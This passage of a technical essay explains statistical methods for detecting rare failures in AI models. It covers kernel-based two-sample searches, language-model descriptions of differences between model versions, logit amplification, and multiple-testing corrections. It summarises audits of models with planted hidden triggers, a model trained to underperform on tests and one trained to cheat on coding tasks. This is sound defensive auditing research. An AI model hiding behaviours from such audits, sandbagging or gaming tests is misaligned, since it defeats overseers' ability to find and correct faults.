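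SparKer also gives each output an anomaly score, 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))), which is above 0.5 where test outputs are more common than expected. The score is more useful for locating a region than for flagging single outputs. In the one-dimensional dense area, it caught only 22% of the added points at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal points. The four detectors in the comparison that judge outputs one at a time caught none.

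### Striped images and false Dante

Grosso and colleagues then tested SparKer on embeddings of images and text, which are closer to what a tester of generative models would use. They added pictures of striped textures to ordinary photographs from ImageNet. ResNet50, a network trained to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories, described each picture by 1,000 numbers. The network had no category for stripes and assigned the striped pictures to other categories with high confidence.

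When striped pictures made up 1% of the test sample, SparKer detected them in 46% of trials at a 5% false-positive rate. Methods designed to detect images unlike the training data detected them in fewer than 20% of trials.

The kernels were a useful description of what the search had found. ResNet50 classified the centres of two of them as "zebra", and the ImageNet photographs with high scores also contained stripes. At a score threshold of 0.95, the search selected 92.5% of the striped pictures and 1.1% of the others. At those rates, nearly half of the selected pictures would be striped if 1% of the sample were, but only about one in 120 would be if the sample had one striped picture in 10,000.

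The text experiment mixed real lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with lines generated by Llama-3-70B, a Meta language model that was asked for random lines from the poem. Each line was represented by a 384-number embedding. Each test sample contained 1,000 lines, of which between 2% and 20% were generated. With 50 generated lines in the sample, SparKer detected them in nearly every trial, and its power was at least five times that of the other methods.

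Two kernels accounted for most of the highest-scoring lines. One pointed to lines that began "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a construction that doesn't appear in the poem. The other pointed to lines that began "E come quei che" ("and like those who"). Dante uses this phrase, but Llama repeated it often and invented new endings for it. As with the goblins, the second pattern is suspicious only because it is repeated.

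This example shows that a learned search can lead a human reader to a specific habit of a language model. But the task was easier than testing a chatbot. The normal lines were by Dante and the planted anomalies were by Llama, whereas a chatbot's good and bad replies would come from the same model and would probably be more alike. The result also depended on Llama repeating itself. Fifty false lines with different openings might have been much harder to detect.

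The researchers also compared CIFAR-10, a collection of real photographs, with CIFAR-5m, which an image generator produced to imitate it. They used 100,000 generated images as the reference and 10,000 real ones as the test sample, and reported a p-value of at most 0.005, or 2.6 sigma. About 200 replicas would give this upper limit if none had a T as large as the observed one, so the true p-value may be much smaller.

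Few people would expect an image generator to match its source exactly, so this result reveals little about rare failures. The choice of reference also matters, because when the generated images are the reference, an excess consists of real images that the generator produces too rarely. Bad generated images would appear as a deficit, possibly where there are no real images. A tester looking for bad outputs should therefore use the generated images as the test sample.

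### Failures much rarer than 1%

None of the experiments on image or text embeddings used an anomaly fraction below 1%. The simpler benchmarks used fractions as low as 0.1%, but had at most five dimensions. SparKer may have more trouble with a failure rate of one in 10,000, because the failures have too little influence while the kernels are wide.

The square-root rule explains this. As Grosso and colleagues point out, a cluster of failures can steer a kernel only if it is large compared with √n, where n is the number of outputs the kernel covers. In the Dante experiment, a kernel covering half of the 1,000 lines would contain an excess of up to 50 false lines, or 2.2 times the chance variation. With ten failures among 100,000 outputs, the excess in a kernel covering half the outputs would be only 0.04 times the chance variation, so the kernel's initial movement would be almost unrelated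 to the failures.

The ten failures would reach three times the chance variation only when a kernel had narrowed to about 11 outputs. Five such kernels would cover about 55 of the 100,000 outputs, so finding the failures would mostly depend on one kernel already being near them. Failures in a sparse part of the representation are easier to find, because a fairly wide kernel there covers few normal outputs. For example, SparKer reached 50% power with only four points in an empty gap.

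More samples help because each kernel can cover a larger share of the outputs. With 1,000,000 outputs and 100 failures, a kernel could cover about 1,100 outputs and the excess would still be detectable at three sigma. Five such kernels would cover about 0.6% of the sample instead of 0.06%.

A less demanding remedy is to search within groups of replies that share a recorded property. Suppose one reply in 10,000 fails, 1% of replies call the browser, and all the failures are among those. The failure rate within that group is then one in 100. A tester who collected 100,000 browser replies would have about 1,000 failures, which would make them much easier for any learned search to find. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which group contains the failures, but has to repeat the search for each group and correct for the number of groups.

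### Checking whether a generator matches its source

Researchers have also used NPLM to check generators that imitate scientific data. These checks show how the test behaves when the two samples differ slightly everywhere, which is a different problem from finding a rare failure.

Cappelli and colleagues trained generators on artificial data with 4, 8, 20 or 30 dimensions, using between 100,000 and 500,000 training points. More training data generally produced a better match. In four dimensions, the median discrepancy fell from 9.9 sigma with 100,000 points to 1.9 sigma with 500,000. In eight dimensions, however, the generator trained on 200,000 points did slightly worse than the one trained on 100,000.

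They then tested FlowSim, a generator that imitates a conventional simulation of particle jets. Each jet had 16 measured properties, and the reference contained 1,000,000 jets from the conventional simulation.

| Generated jets tested | Median discrepancy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 sigma |
| 10,000 | 1.0 sigma |
| 50,000 | 3.8 sigma |
| 200,000 | 11.8 sigma |

The generator was the same in every row, so the larger samples only made its small errors easier to detect. Cappelli and colleagues suggest using such results to decide how many events a generator can supply before its errors become visible, which is sensible when the generator replaces a simulation.

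The largest sigma values are approximate because they are extrapolated. The researchers had only 200 calibration replicas for each sample size, enough to measure p-values down to about 0.005. They obtained 11.8 sigma by fitting a chi-square curve to the replicas and extending it far beyond them. They checked that the curve fitted in each case, but say they don't clearly understand why it does. The extrapolation is good enough to conclude that 200,000 jets reveal a discrepancy, but not to distinguish 11 sigma from 12.

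The choice of reference also affected the result here. With 40,000 points in the four-dimensional experiment, the median was 5.9 sigma when real data were the reference and 4.1 sigma when generated data were. The researchers attribute the difference to the generator placing some outputs where there are almost no real data. These outputs stand out against a reference of real data, which is another reason to use the generator's outputs as the test sample.

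Cappelli and colleagues also examined the 1% of generated points with the highest scores. For their worst four-dimensional generator, these points were concentrated in the tails of the distribution, where the generator was least accurate. For their best one, the points were spread more evenly because most of the high scores were due to chance. There will be a top 1% whether or not the generator has failed, so the tester needs the p-value as well as the highest-scoring points.

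### Allowing for errors in a fitted reference

Replacing the reference outputs with a density model fitted to them adds no information about normal behaviour, however many new examples the model generates. It can also cause false alarms.

Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, show why with a simple example. They fit a normal distribution to data that really are normally distributed, so the model has the right form. But with 10,000 training points, its estimate of the mean is typically off by about 0.01 standard deviations. A test with 1,000,000 new points can measure the mean to within 0.001, so it easily detects the error. In their experiments, the test rejected the fitted model once the number of test points exceeded roughly the number of training points.

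The usual null hypothesis is that the fitted model is exactly right. Badaracco and colleagues replace it with the hypothesis that the data fit some model within the uncertainty of the fit. Let v be the shifts in the fitted parameters, each measured in units of its own uncertainty, and let α be the amplitudes of 500 local kernels. The test statistic is

t = 2 [max ℓ(v, α) − max ℓ(v, 0)]

where ℓ is the log-likelihood with penalties for large values of v and α. The second term lets the fitted model adjust itself to the test data as far as its uncertainty reasonably allows. The first also lets the local kernels add excesses or deficits, so t measures only what the adjustments can't explain.

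The researchers tested this on two-dimensional data with a known distribution and 100,000 training points. A correctly calibrated test has a median p-value of 0.5 when nothing is wrong. The standard test met this standard with fewer than 10,000 test points, but its median p-value fell to almost zero at 100,000. Their preferred version of the new test was still correctly calibrated at 200,000. It calibrates t by drawing new training samples from the fitted model and refitting the model to each, so it also accounts for training runs that produce different fits.

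This method accounts for errors from limited training data, but not for a model that has the wrong form. It is also hard to apply to embeddings with many dimensions, because it relies on Gaussian mixture models, whose parameter uncertainty it can calculate. With 256 dimensions and 64 components, such a model would have more than two million parameters. The demonstrations used two and four dimensions. In tests with ensembles of neural networks instead, the estimated uncertainties were too small for large test samples.

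*Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2025) tests NPLM against other two-sample methods. Badaracco and colleagues report that in one earlier comparison of such tests, the Neyman–Pearson approach, on which NPLM is based, was the most robust overall but needed more computation.

### Applying a learned search to a chat model

For the chat-model set-up described earlier, real replies from the old model are a better reference than a density model fitted to them. The old model generated four replies to each prompt, and these can also supply calibration replicas. To make a replica, the tester picks one of the four replies to each prompt at random as the test reply and leaves the other three in the reference. The tester can repeat this to make as many replicas as there is compute to train on, all with the right mixture of prompts. No reply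 appears in both samples of the same comparison, which is important because duplicates would make the samples look too similar.

Style changes are likely to cause more trouble than calibration, because a search with five kernels may use all five on style. The tester could add kernels, but that lowers the power to detect each rare failure.

The test designed by Badaracco and colleagues suggests a better approach, in which the null hypothesis allows a few broad changes, such as a shift in length or tone, and the alternative adds local kernels. A region would then count as an excess only if the broad changes couldn't explain it. They say their test can include other sources of uncertainty, but they have not yet done this, and the idea would need testing on language models. The tester would also have to keep the allowed changes broad, because a null hypothesis flexible enough to fit a small cluster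 would hide the failure.

Until somebody tests this, SparKer seems most useful for failures that make up at least about 1% of some recognisable group of replies. After scanning the recorded properties, a tester can run SparKer within the larger groups. The tester can check that a search is able to find anything by planting a few dozen artificial failures of different kinds among the old model's replies and measuring how often the search detects them.

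## Searching for differences that can be stated in words

SparKer produces kernel centres and a list of high-scoring outputs, but a person still has to work out what those outputs have in common. Another kind of search starts with a verbal description. A language model, the proposer, reads some outputs from each sample and writes a sentence about how the samples differ, such as "the reply uses the browser to do arithmetic". A second model, the scorer, then checks the sentence on outputs the proposer has not read.

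The sentence plays the part of a region, because it separates the outputs it describes from all the others. Let h(x) be 1 if the sentence is true of output x and 0 if it isn't. The tester wants to know whether

V(h) = E_test[h(x)] − E_ref[h(x)]

is above zero, where E denotes an average over a sample. This is the same comparison of counts as before, without any coordinates.

### Describing differences between collections of text

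The method began as a way to compare collections of text. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked how the two groups differed. They repeated this with other texts until they had 60 sentences, each describing a possible difference. A second model checked each sentence on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection.

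"Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language" tested whether a language model could state how two collections of texts differ, using 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. On its own, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had a sentence close to a human description among its top five in 7% of cases. Training the model for the task and checking its candidate sentences raised this to 61%, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%. But the collections in each pair were the two classes of a labelled dataset, such as texts on a topic and texts on other topics, so the difference appeared in a large share of the texts.

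In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also gave the proposer the user's goal, such as learning how the side effects of two drugs differ. On 675 real problems, the proposer's candidates were relevant 31% more often with the goal than without it. A tester could set a broad goal, such as finding replies that might mislead a user. This would steer the proposer away from harmless changes in style, but probably also away from goblins.

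### The side-effects study

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to pairs consisting of a model and a modified version of it. The researchers grouped prompts by subject and had both models answer every prompt. Within each group, they split the data by prompt, so all replies to a given prompt went to either the proposer or the scorer. Otherwise, the scorer could be given near-copies of the replies on which the sentence was based.

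The proposer, GPT-5, reads 20 replies from each model and describes the difference in at most 100 words. The scorer, a cheaper Qwen model, receives that description and one held-out prompt with its reply, but not the identity of the model that wrote the reply. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply matches the description of the original model.

A Mann–Whitney test then checks whether the original model's replies tend to score higher than the modified model's, that is, whether the AUROC is above 0.5. With N scored replies, half from each model, chance moves the AUROC by about 1/√(3N), or 0.03 for 400 replies. The researchers used between 80 and 400 replies per description and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to hold the false discovery rate at 5%.

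To check whether the method recovers a known difference, the researchers instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Hindu or somebody who wants power. They ran this four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts about the other 35 subjects. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the test. At least one description matched the assigned persona in every run, and 65% of the subjects across all runs produced a match. A language model judged the matches. On a sample, it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

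The recovery rate depended on how readily the model followed the instruction. It ranged from 88% of subjects for a wish to influence the world to 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed. Because the instruction accompanied every prompt, these figures measure how well the method finds broad changes. They are little evidence of how well it would find a fault in one reply out of 10,000.

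The researchers then examined three real modifications. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed in three runs.

| Modification | Statements about values and personality (135 descriptions) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts in Llama-3-8B | 41 | 37 | 13 |
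| Making Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on reasoning worked step by step, as expected, but it also rejected harmful ideas more consistently. The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had set a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model also turned prompts into questionnaires and was more willing to justify harm. Scores on a standard yes-or-no test of the same statements about values and personality had moved by only 0.015 on average, so the fixed test missed these side effects.

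The model that had forgotten Harry Potter left blanks or gave vague and incorrect completions of the Wikipedia sentences. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with an AUROC of at most 0.644.

Pope and colleagues take the zero in the table as evidence that their method doesn't invent differences. That is reasonable, but a small difference would also produce a zero. With 400 scored replies and 135 descriptions, a lone description needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to pass.

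A description can pass even if parts of it are false. The proposer often combines several claims in one description, and the score may depend on only one of them. Testing each claim separately would show which ones hold. This is affordable at the researchers' average cost of about $0.09 per description, although it increases the number of tests.

The proposer also tends to keep finding the most obvious difference. After every ten or so successful descriptions, the researchers summarised the themes already covered and prompted it to look for something else. In one comparison, this reduced the number of descriptions that passed from 124 to 117 out of 135 and made their wording slightly more varied. This step could be more useful in a search for faults, where a change of style might otherwise account for every finding. Making SparKer's kernels ignore a change of tone is much harder.

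### Reading every reply and writing new prompts

A proposer can work from more than 20 replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the differences between two models' replies to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts. They clustered the differences, had a model summarise each cluster in a sentence, and tested the sentences on 500 other prompts.

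They report how often a sentence applies separately from how often it picks the right model when it does, which matters a great deal for localised failures. One of their models was trained on risky financial advice, and the sentence saying that it gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%). It identified the right model all 17 times, which would have a chance of one in 131,000 if the models were equally likely to give such advice. A sentence that applied to all 500 prompts and was right 51.7% of the time would also be right 17 more times than it was wrong, but that is less than one standard deviation above chance.

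The same study compared this language-model method with a sparse-autoencoder method adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. The two were about equally accurate, but the autoencoder method's findings were more literal. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables, the language-model method described tables, while the autoencoder method described pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that the model with the risky financial training wrote much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

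Both methods missed a planted habit of assuming that the user is a woman. Few of the WildChat prompts could have triggered it, and even those rarely did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to overcome the limits of a fixed set of prompts by letting an agent write its own. The agent can request up to five replies per prompt from each model, over at most ten rounds, and follow up on anything suspicious. One real difference it found was that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories Elias Thorne.

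The team also planted behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions, such as avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. The agents were generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. They rarely reported a difference when the two models were the same. But they missed the assumption about the user's gender too, and reported other differences that training had introduced.

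### When one output in 10,000 is bad

If a proposer reads 20 test outputs and one output in 10,000 is bad, the chance that it sees a bad one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰, or 0.2%. The chance that it sees two, which it might need in order to notice a pattern, is about one in 500,000. With Pope and colleagues' 200 groups of prompts, the proposer would read 4,000 of the modified model's replies and have a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 30,000 outputs in 1,500 batches. Even then, a batch containing a failure would usually have one odd reply among 19 normal ones, and the proposer is instructed to describe how the two sets differ. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare failures.

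The scoring step has a similar weakness. Suppose the proposer somehow writes a perfect description of the failure, and the scorer ranks every failure above every normal reply but orders the normal replies at random. If λ is the failure rate, the AUROC is

λ + (1 − λ)/2 = ½ + λ/2

which is 0.50005 for one failure in 10,000. Reaching three sigma would take about 1.2 billion scored replies. The Mann–Whitney test is a whole-sample test here, and the random ordering of normal replies hides the failures.

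A yes-or-no question avoids this. If the scorer marks only replies that clearly fit the description, the tester can count the marked replies in each sample. Ten marks among 100,000 test replies and none among 100,000 reference replies give a p-value of 0.001. At the token use and prices that Pope and colleagues report, scoring 100,000 short replies would cost about $8, so the number of descriptions to check is a bigger obstacle than the number of replies.

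### Ranking outputs before the proposer reads them

An anomaly score can raise the chance that the proposer is shown a failure. Suppose 100,000 test outputs contain ten failures, and the proposer draws its 20 outputs from the 1,000 with the highest scores. If all ten failures are among those 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one rises from 0.2% to 18%. A more realistic score might have an AUROC of 0.90. If its values for failures and for other outputs were normally distributed with equal spread, only about three failures would be in the top 1,000, and the chance would be 6%.

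Grouping the 1,000 outputs by similarity should help more, because the proposer would then see similar failures together. A learned search such as SparKer produces such groups directly. The reference outputs shown to the proposer should also be high-scoring. If the score favours long replies and the tester ranks only the test sample, the proposer will correctly report that the test replies are longer, but that difference will come from the ranking rather than the model.

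Ranking has a precedent in Zhong and colleagues' 2022 system. It trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart and filled some of the proposer's prompts with texts from the 5% or 20% classified most confidently.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* raises the failure rate itself. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. With logits from before and after a round of training, the tester samples from

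amplified = after + α(after − before)

where α is a positive constant, so the change due to training becomes larger. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. The model then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a user's marriage about once in 10,000 replies. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. A proposer that read 20 amplified replies would have a 49% chance of seeing a harmful one.

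This helps a lot when both models' logits are available, but it only amplifies what training changed, so faults that both models share stay rare. It also exaggerates harmless changes, and the right α ranged from 0.3 to 20 across experiments. The model wouldn't normally give the amplified replies, so the scorer has to test the resulting description on ordinary ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a related decoding method for fine-tuned models.

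### Ranking prompts by activation-matched fine-tuning

Some failures are rare because few prompts set them off, so a tester can also rank prompts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a second model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include whatever triggers the hidden behaviour, so the clean model shouldn't learn it. For a new prompt x, one version of their score is

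s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^clean(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

where h_l is the list of activations at layer l and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the clean model has not learned.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each and measured how highly the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Eight models with hidden triggers scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. A model trained to underperform on tests scored 0.87. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 1.00, but only one group was relevant to it, and nearly all of the model's additional training had been in that area. Two Chinese models tested for political censorship scored 0.30 and 0.22, little better than the 0.16 expected by chance.

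Prompts that resemble a trigger can also score highly. One model had a hidden response to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal prompts, which is a convincing clue. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, but this would be weak evidence on its own, because one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance.

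The method needs access to both models' activations, and it ranks prompts but doesn't describe what goes wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest using the ranking to guide a human auditor. It could also guide a proposer, if the tester generates many replies from both models to the highest-ranked prompts.

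### Why the validation data must stay apart

Ranking and proposing both pick out the most striking differences in the data, and some of these will be due to chance. Suppose two identical models have the same 1,000 harmless habits, and each habit appears about ten times in a sample of 100,000 replies. There is a fair chance that at least one habit will appear 20 times in one model's sample and four times in the other's. A good ranking method will find this difference, and a good proposer will describe it accurately. Testing the difference on the same replies would give a p-value of 0.0008, but in new samples of the same size the habit would appear about ten times for each model.

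The tester should therefore set validation prompts aside before fitting an anomaly score, ranking outputs or writing a description. In their 2023 study, Zhong and colleagues split each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. The proposer's examples came from the exploration half, and the system calculated p-values on that same half. It filtered out weak candidates by dropping any sentence with a p-value above 0.001, but the evidence for a finding came from human judgements on the validation half.

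When failures are rare, holding data back for validation leaves few of them in each part of the sample. If a test sample of 100,000 replies contains ten failures and the tester uses half the sample for validation, that half will contain about five. If five replies are marked there and none in an equally large reference sample, the p-value falls only to 0.03. With a reference sample three times as large and still no marked replies, it falls to 0.001.

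The anomaly score can still save work during validation. Once the tester has fixed the score and a threshold, the scorer needs to read only the validation outputs above that threshold, as long as the same rule applies to both samples. This misses failures below the threshold but keeps the comparison fair.

### Errors and blind spots of the scorer

A scorer that wrongly marks normal replies makes the region larger. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 outputs, lowering the scorer's false-positive rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would cut the number of test outputs needed to reach three sigma from nine million to 90,000. A scorer that misses half of the failures halves the excess, so the tester needs four times as many outputs.

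A stronger model can recheck the marked replies, which takes much less compute than having it read every reply. It will remove fewer false positives than expected from its own error rate if both models misjudge the same replies.

Pope and colleagues tested how much the scorer matters by repeating their searches with two others. For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with Qwen, 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 17 with GPT-5 nano. With all three scorers, the searches found the most differences in the model trained on reasoning and the fewest in the one made to forget Harry Potter. The broad conclusions therefore seem sound, but individual findings may depend on the scorer.

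Random errors reduce power without causing false findings, since they affect both samples equally. Biased errors can cause false findings when the models differ in style. Suppose a scorer tends to call long replies overconfident. If the new model writes longer replies, the description "is overconfident" could pass a blinded test on fresh data even though only length has changed, not confidence. To catch such errors, a person should read a few dozen marked replies from each model without knowing their source. A simple program is better still when it can check the description. Kempf and colleagues used this kind of check to confirm that the share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

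The scorer cannot detect some faults. It may make the same factual error as the model under test. It also judges one reply, or one pair of replies, at a time, so it can check "the hero is called Elias Thorne" but not "the stories have less varied heroes", which describes a whole sample. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues prevented their 2022 proposer from writing about a group as a whole. A proposer could detect such a pattern, but someone would have to turn it into a claim about individual replies before the scorer could check it.

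### What a sentence adds to a region

A single sentence can describe failures that are far apart in an embedding. Calculator hacking might occur in replies to questions about cooking, tax and physics, which a topic-based embedding would scatter among thousands of normal replies. The description "Uses the browser to do arithmetic" groups them in one region with very few normal replies, provided the scorer can read the tool log. The description also applies when the tester changes the embedding, the prompts or the model. Pope and colleagues tested each description on prompts from other groups, and the average AUROC usually fell only moderately, for example from 0.74 to 0.69.

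Readable findings are also easier to act on. A developer who learns that an edited model keeps mentioning Albania can look for Albania among the edits and write new prompts to see when the model mentions it.

The proposer can only find differences that it can detect and put into words, whereas a geometric search can flag a compact group of replies before anyone understands what connects them. For rare failures, it makes sense to use an anomaly score or a learned search to select the proposer's input, then turn its sentence into a yes-or-no question and use that to count failures in the validation data. If no sentence fits the group, the tester should keep the region that contains it and test that region directly on the same data.

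## Correcting for the number of places searched

In the running example, ten failures among 100,000 outputs raise the count in one small region from an expected 1 to 11. If the tester chose that region beforehand, the local p-value is 0.00000001. This is the probability of an excess at least this large in that region if nothing is wrong. A tester who doesn't know where the failures are might divide the representation into 100,000 such regions and report the most crowded one. That tester needs the global p-value, the probability of an excess at least this significant anywhere in the search if nothing is wrong. Here it is about 0.001, or 100,000 times the local p-value.

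Quoting the local p-value overstates the evidence, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. If nothing is wrong and each of 100,000 regions holds one output on average, chance alone should still produce about one region with eight or more.

Searching widely reduces sensitivity less than you might expect from a trial factor of 100,000, because the p-value falls very quickly as the count rises. For a region that normally contains one output, the table shows how many it would need to contain for a global result of three sigma.

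| Regions searched | Outputs needed in one region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 11 |
| 10,000,000 | 13 |

These figures assume that the tester knows the expected count exactly. With the earlier estimate from 1,000,000 reference outputs, the local p-value was 0.0000005. Searching 100,000 regions gives a global p-value of about 0.05, which is weak evidence. The region would need about 13 test outputs to return to three sigma.

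### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of regions is the Bonferroni correction:

p_global ≤ N × p_min

It works because the probability that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. This is true however the regions depend on one another, so the correction is always safe. If the regions are independent, the exact answer is the Šidák correction, the formula that the CDF researchers used to combine their mass distributions:

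p_global = 1 − (1 − p_min)ᴺ

The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections are nearly the same when the corrected p-value is small. With 100,000 regions and a smallest p-value of 0.0000005, Bonferroni gives 0.050 and Šidák gives 0.049.

Dependence between regions makes a much larger difference. If a tester searched 100,000 copies of the same region, the true trial factor would be 1, but both formulas would still correct for 100,000. Choudalakis describes the cases in between with an effective number of tests Ñ, which satisfies

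P(at least one p-value ≤ α) = 1 − (1 − α)^Ñ

Ñ lies between 1, when all the tests always agree, and N, when they are independent. Bonferroni can lose a lot of power on heavily overlapping windows, because their Ñ is small compared with N, but it loses almost none on separate bins, which are close to independent.

Both corrections control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false finding in the whole search.

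### Limiting the share of false alarms

A tester who can check findings cheaply may accept a few false ones in exchange for missing fewer failures. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. The tester chooses a target share q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank k for which

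p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m

The k regions with the smallest p-values are the findings. A rough estimate shows where the rule comes from. If no region contains a failure, about mt of the m regions will have p-values below t. If k regions have p-values below t, the share of false findings among them should be at most about mt/k, and the rule keeps that share at or below q.

Suppose five of 100,000 regions have p-values of 0.000004 and the rest have much larger ones. Bonferroni at a 10% error rate requires a p-value of at most 0.000001, so it reports none of the five. Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% allows p-values up to 5 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.000005 at rank five, so it reports all five. If only one region had a p-value of 0.000004, its threshold would be 0.000001 and Benjamini–Hochberg wouldn't report it either.

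Araz and Spannowsky demonstrate the procedure on 200 simulated regions, ten of which contain a real signal. Reporting every region with a p-value below 0.05 would add about ten false findings. At q = 10%, their example list contained all ten real signals and two false ones. Its false share of 17% can exceed the 10% target because the guarantee applies to the average over many searches. Over 2,000 repetitions at each target level, the average false share stayed at or below the target.

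The guarantee holds for independent p-values, and also under a form of positive dependence in which a low p-value in one normal region never makes low p-values elsewhere less likely. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proved that conformal p-values computed from one shared reference sample satisfy this condition. For other kinds of dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With 100,000 regions this sum is about 12, so a tester who wants a 10% false discovery rate must run the test at about 0.8%. Araz and Spannowsky recommend this version for conformal p-values that use weights, separate groups or overlapping windows, because nobody has proved that those p-values have the required positive dependence.

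The procedure can also set the threshold for flagging single outputs. Suppose ten of 1,000,000 test outputs score above every reference output. At q = 10%, the procedure can flag them only if their p-values are at most 10 × 0.1/1,000,000, or one in a million. This requires at least 999,999 reference outputs, all scoring below the ten test outputs.

In their review of the look-elsewhere effect, Grosso and colleagues compare the two kinds of control in a simulated search over 50 classes of particle collision, ten of which contain a signal of varying strength. They repeat the search 3,000 times with an error rate of 5%.

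| Method | Searches with any false finding | Real signals found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4% | 3.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22% | 4.9 |

Without correction, 85% of searches produced at least one false finding, and one in five reported classes was false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reduced the share of false classes to about 4%.

The choice depends on what happens after a finding. If one finding is enough to stop a release or support a public accusation against another company's model, the tester should control the chance of any false alarm. If each finding only leads somebody to read 30 replies, it makes more sense to control the share of findings that are false alarms.

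Controlling the false discovery rate can mislead a tester who compares two versions of a chat model. Suppose a search with q = 5% reports 1,000 regions, of which 950 are real differences and 50 are due to chance. The tester recognises 940 of the real differences as harmless changes in style and discards them. Of the 60 findings left, 50 are false. The guarantee applied only to the full list, and the harmless differences made the threshold more lenient. Bonferroni avoids this problem because it limits the chance that the list contains any false findings, and discarding findings cannot raise that chance.

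When regions overlap, the same failure can also be counted several times. Araz and Spannowsky chose not to use Benjamini–Hochberg in their search for a single particle for this reason, since one real signal would appear in several neighbouring windows. A tester should first merge regions that contain mostly the same outputs.

### Rerunning the whole search

Bonferroni requires a list of regions, and it overcorrects when they overlap. The calibration replicas described earlier avoid both problems, because overlapping regions overlap in the replicas too. If the tester reruns the entire search on B of them, the global p-value is

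p_global = (1 + number of replicas with a result at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

In one of Grosso and colleagues' simulations, the search tested for a bump at 350 closely spaced positions. A Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value by 350, but the replicas gave a trial factor of only about 50 for an excess of 3.2 sigma.

Replicas can come from three sources. Physicists usually simulate them, which requires an accurate model of normal data. Shuffling the labels "test" and "reference" requires only that the samples be interchangeable when nothing is wrong. Resampling the observed data with replacement, known as the bootstrap, assumes that those data show normal behaviour, which is what the search is meant to test. For a chat model, shuffling labels within each prompt is usually the best option, since it needs no model of normal replies.

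Each replica has to go through every step that depended on the data. If the tester picked the number of clusters because it gave the clearest result, the program must pick it the same way for each replica. A program can't repeat a decision that a person made on a hunch after looking at the results.

Physicists have used simulated data to calibrate a person's judgement. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about GAME, a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones. On its first use, the experimenter picked out two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. A chatbot tester could run the search on the real data and on 99 label-shuffled copies, then ask a human or model reviewer which of the 100 lists of suspicious replies shows a real fault. If nothing is wrong, the reviewer has a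 1% chance of choosing the real list.

The number of replicas limits how small the p-value can be, as it did for SparKer. Grosso and colleagues estimate that five sigma requires around ten million replicas. This is feasible when each replica only requires a recount in fixed regions, but if each required a minute of training, the full set would take 19 years of computing time.

### Searches within searches

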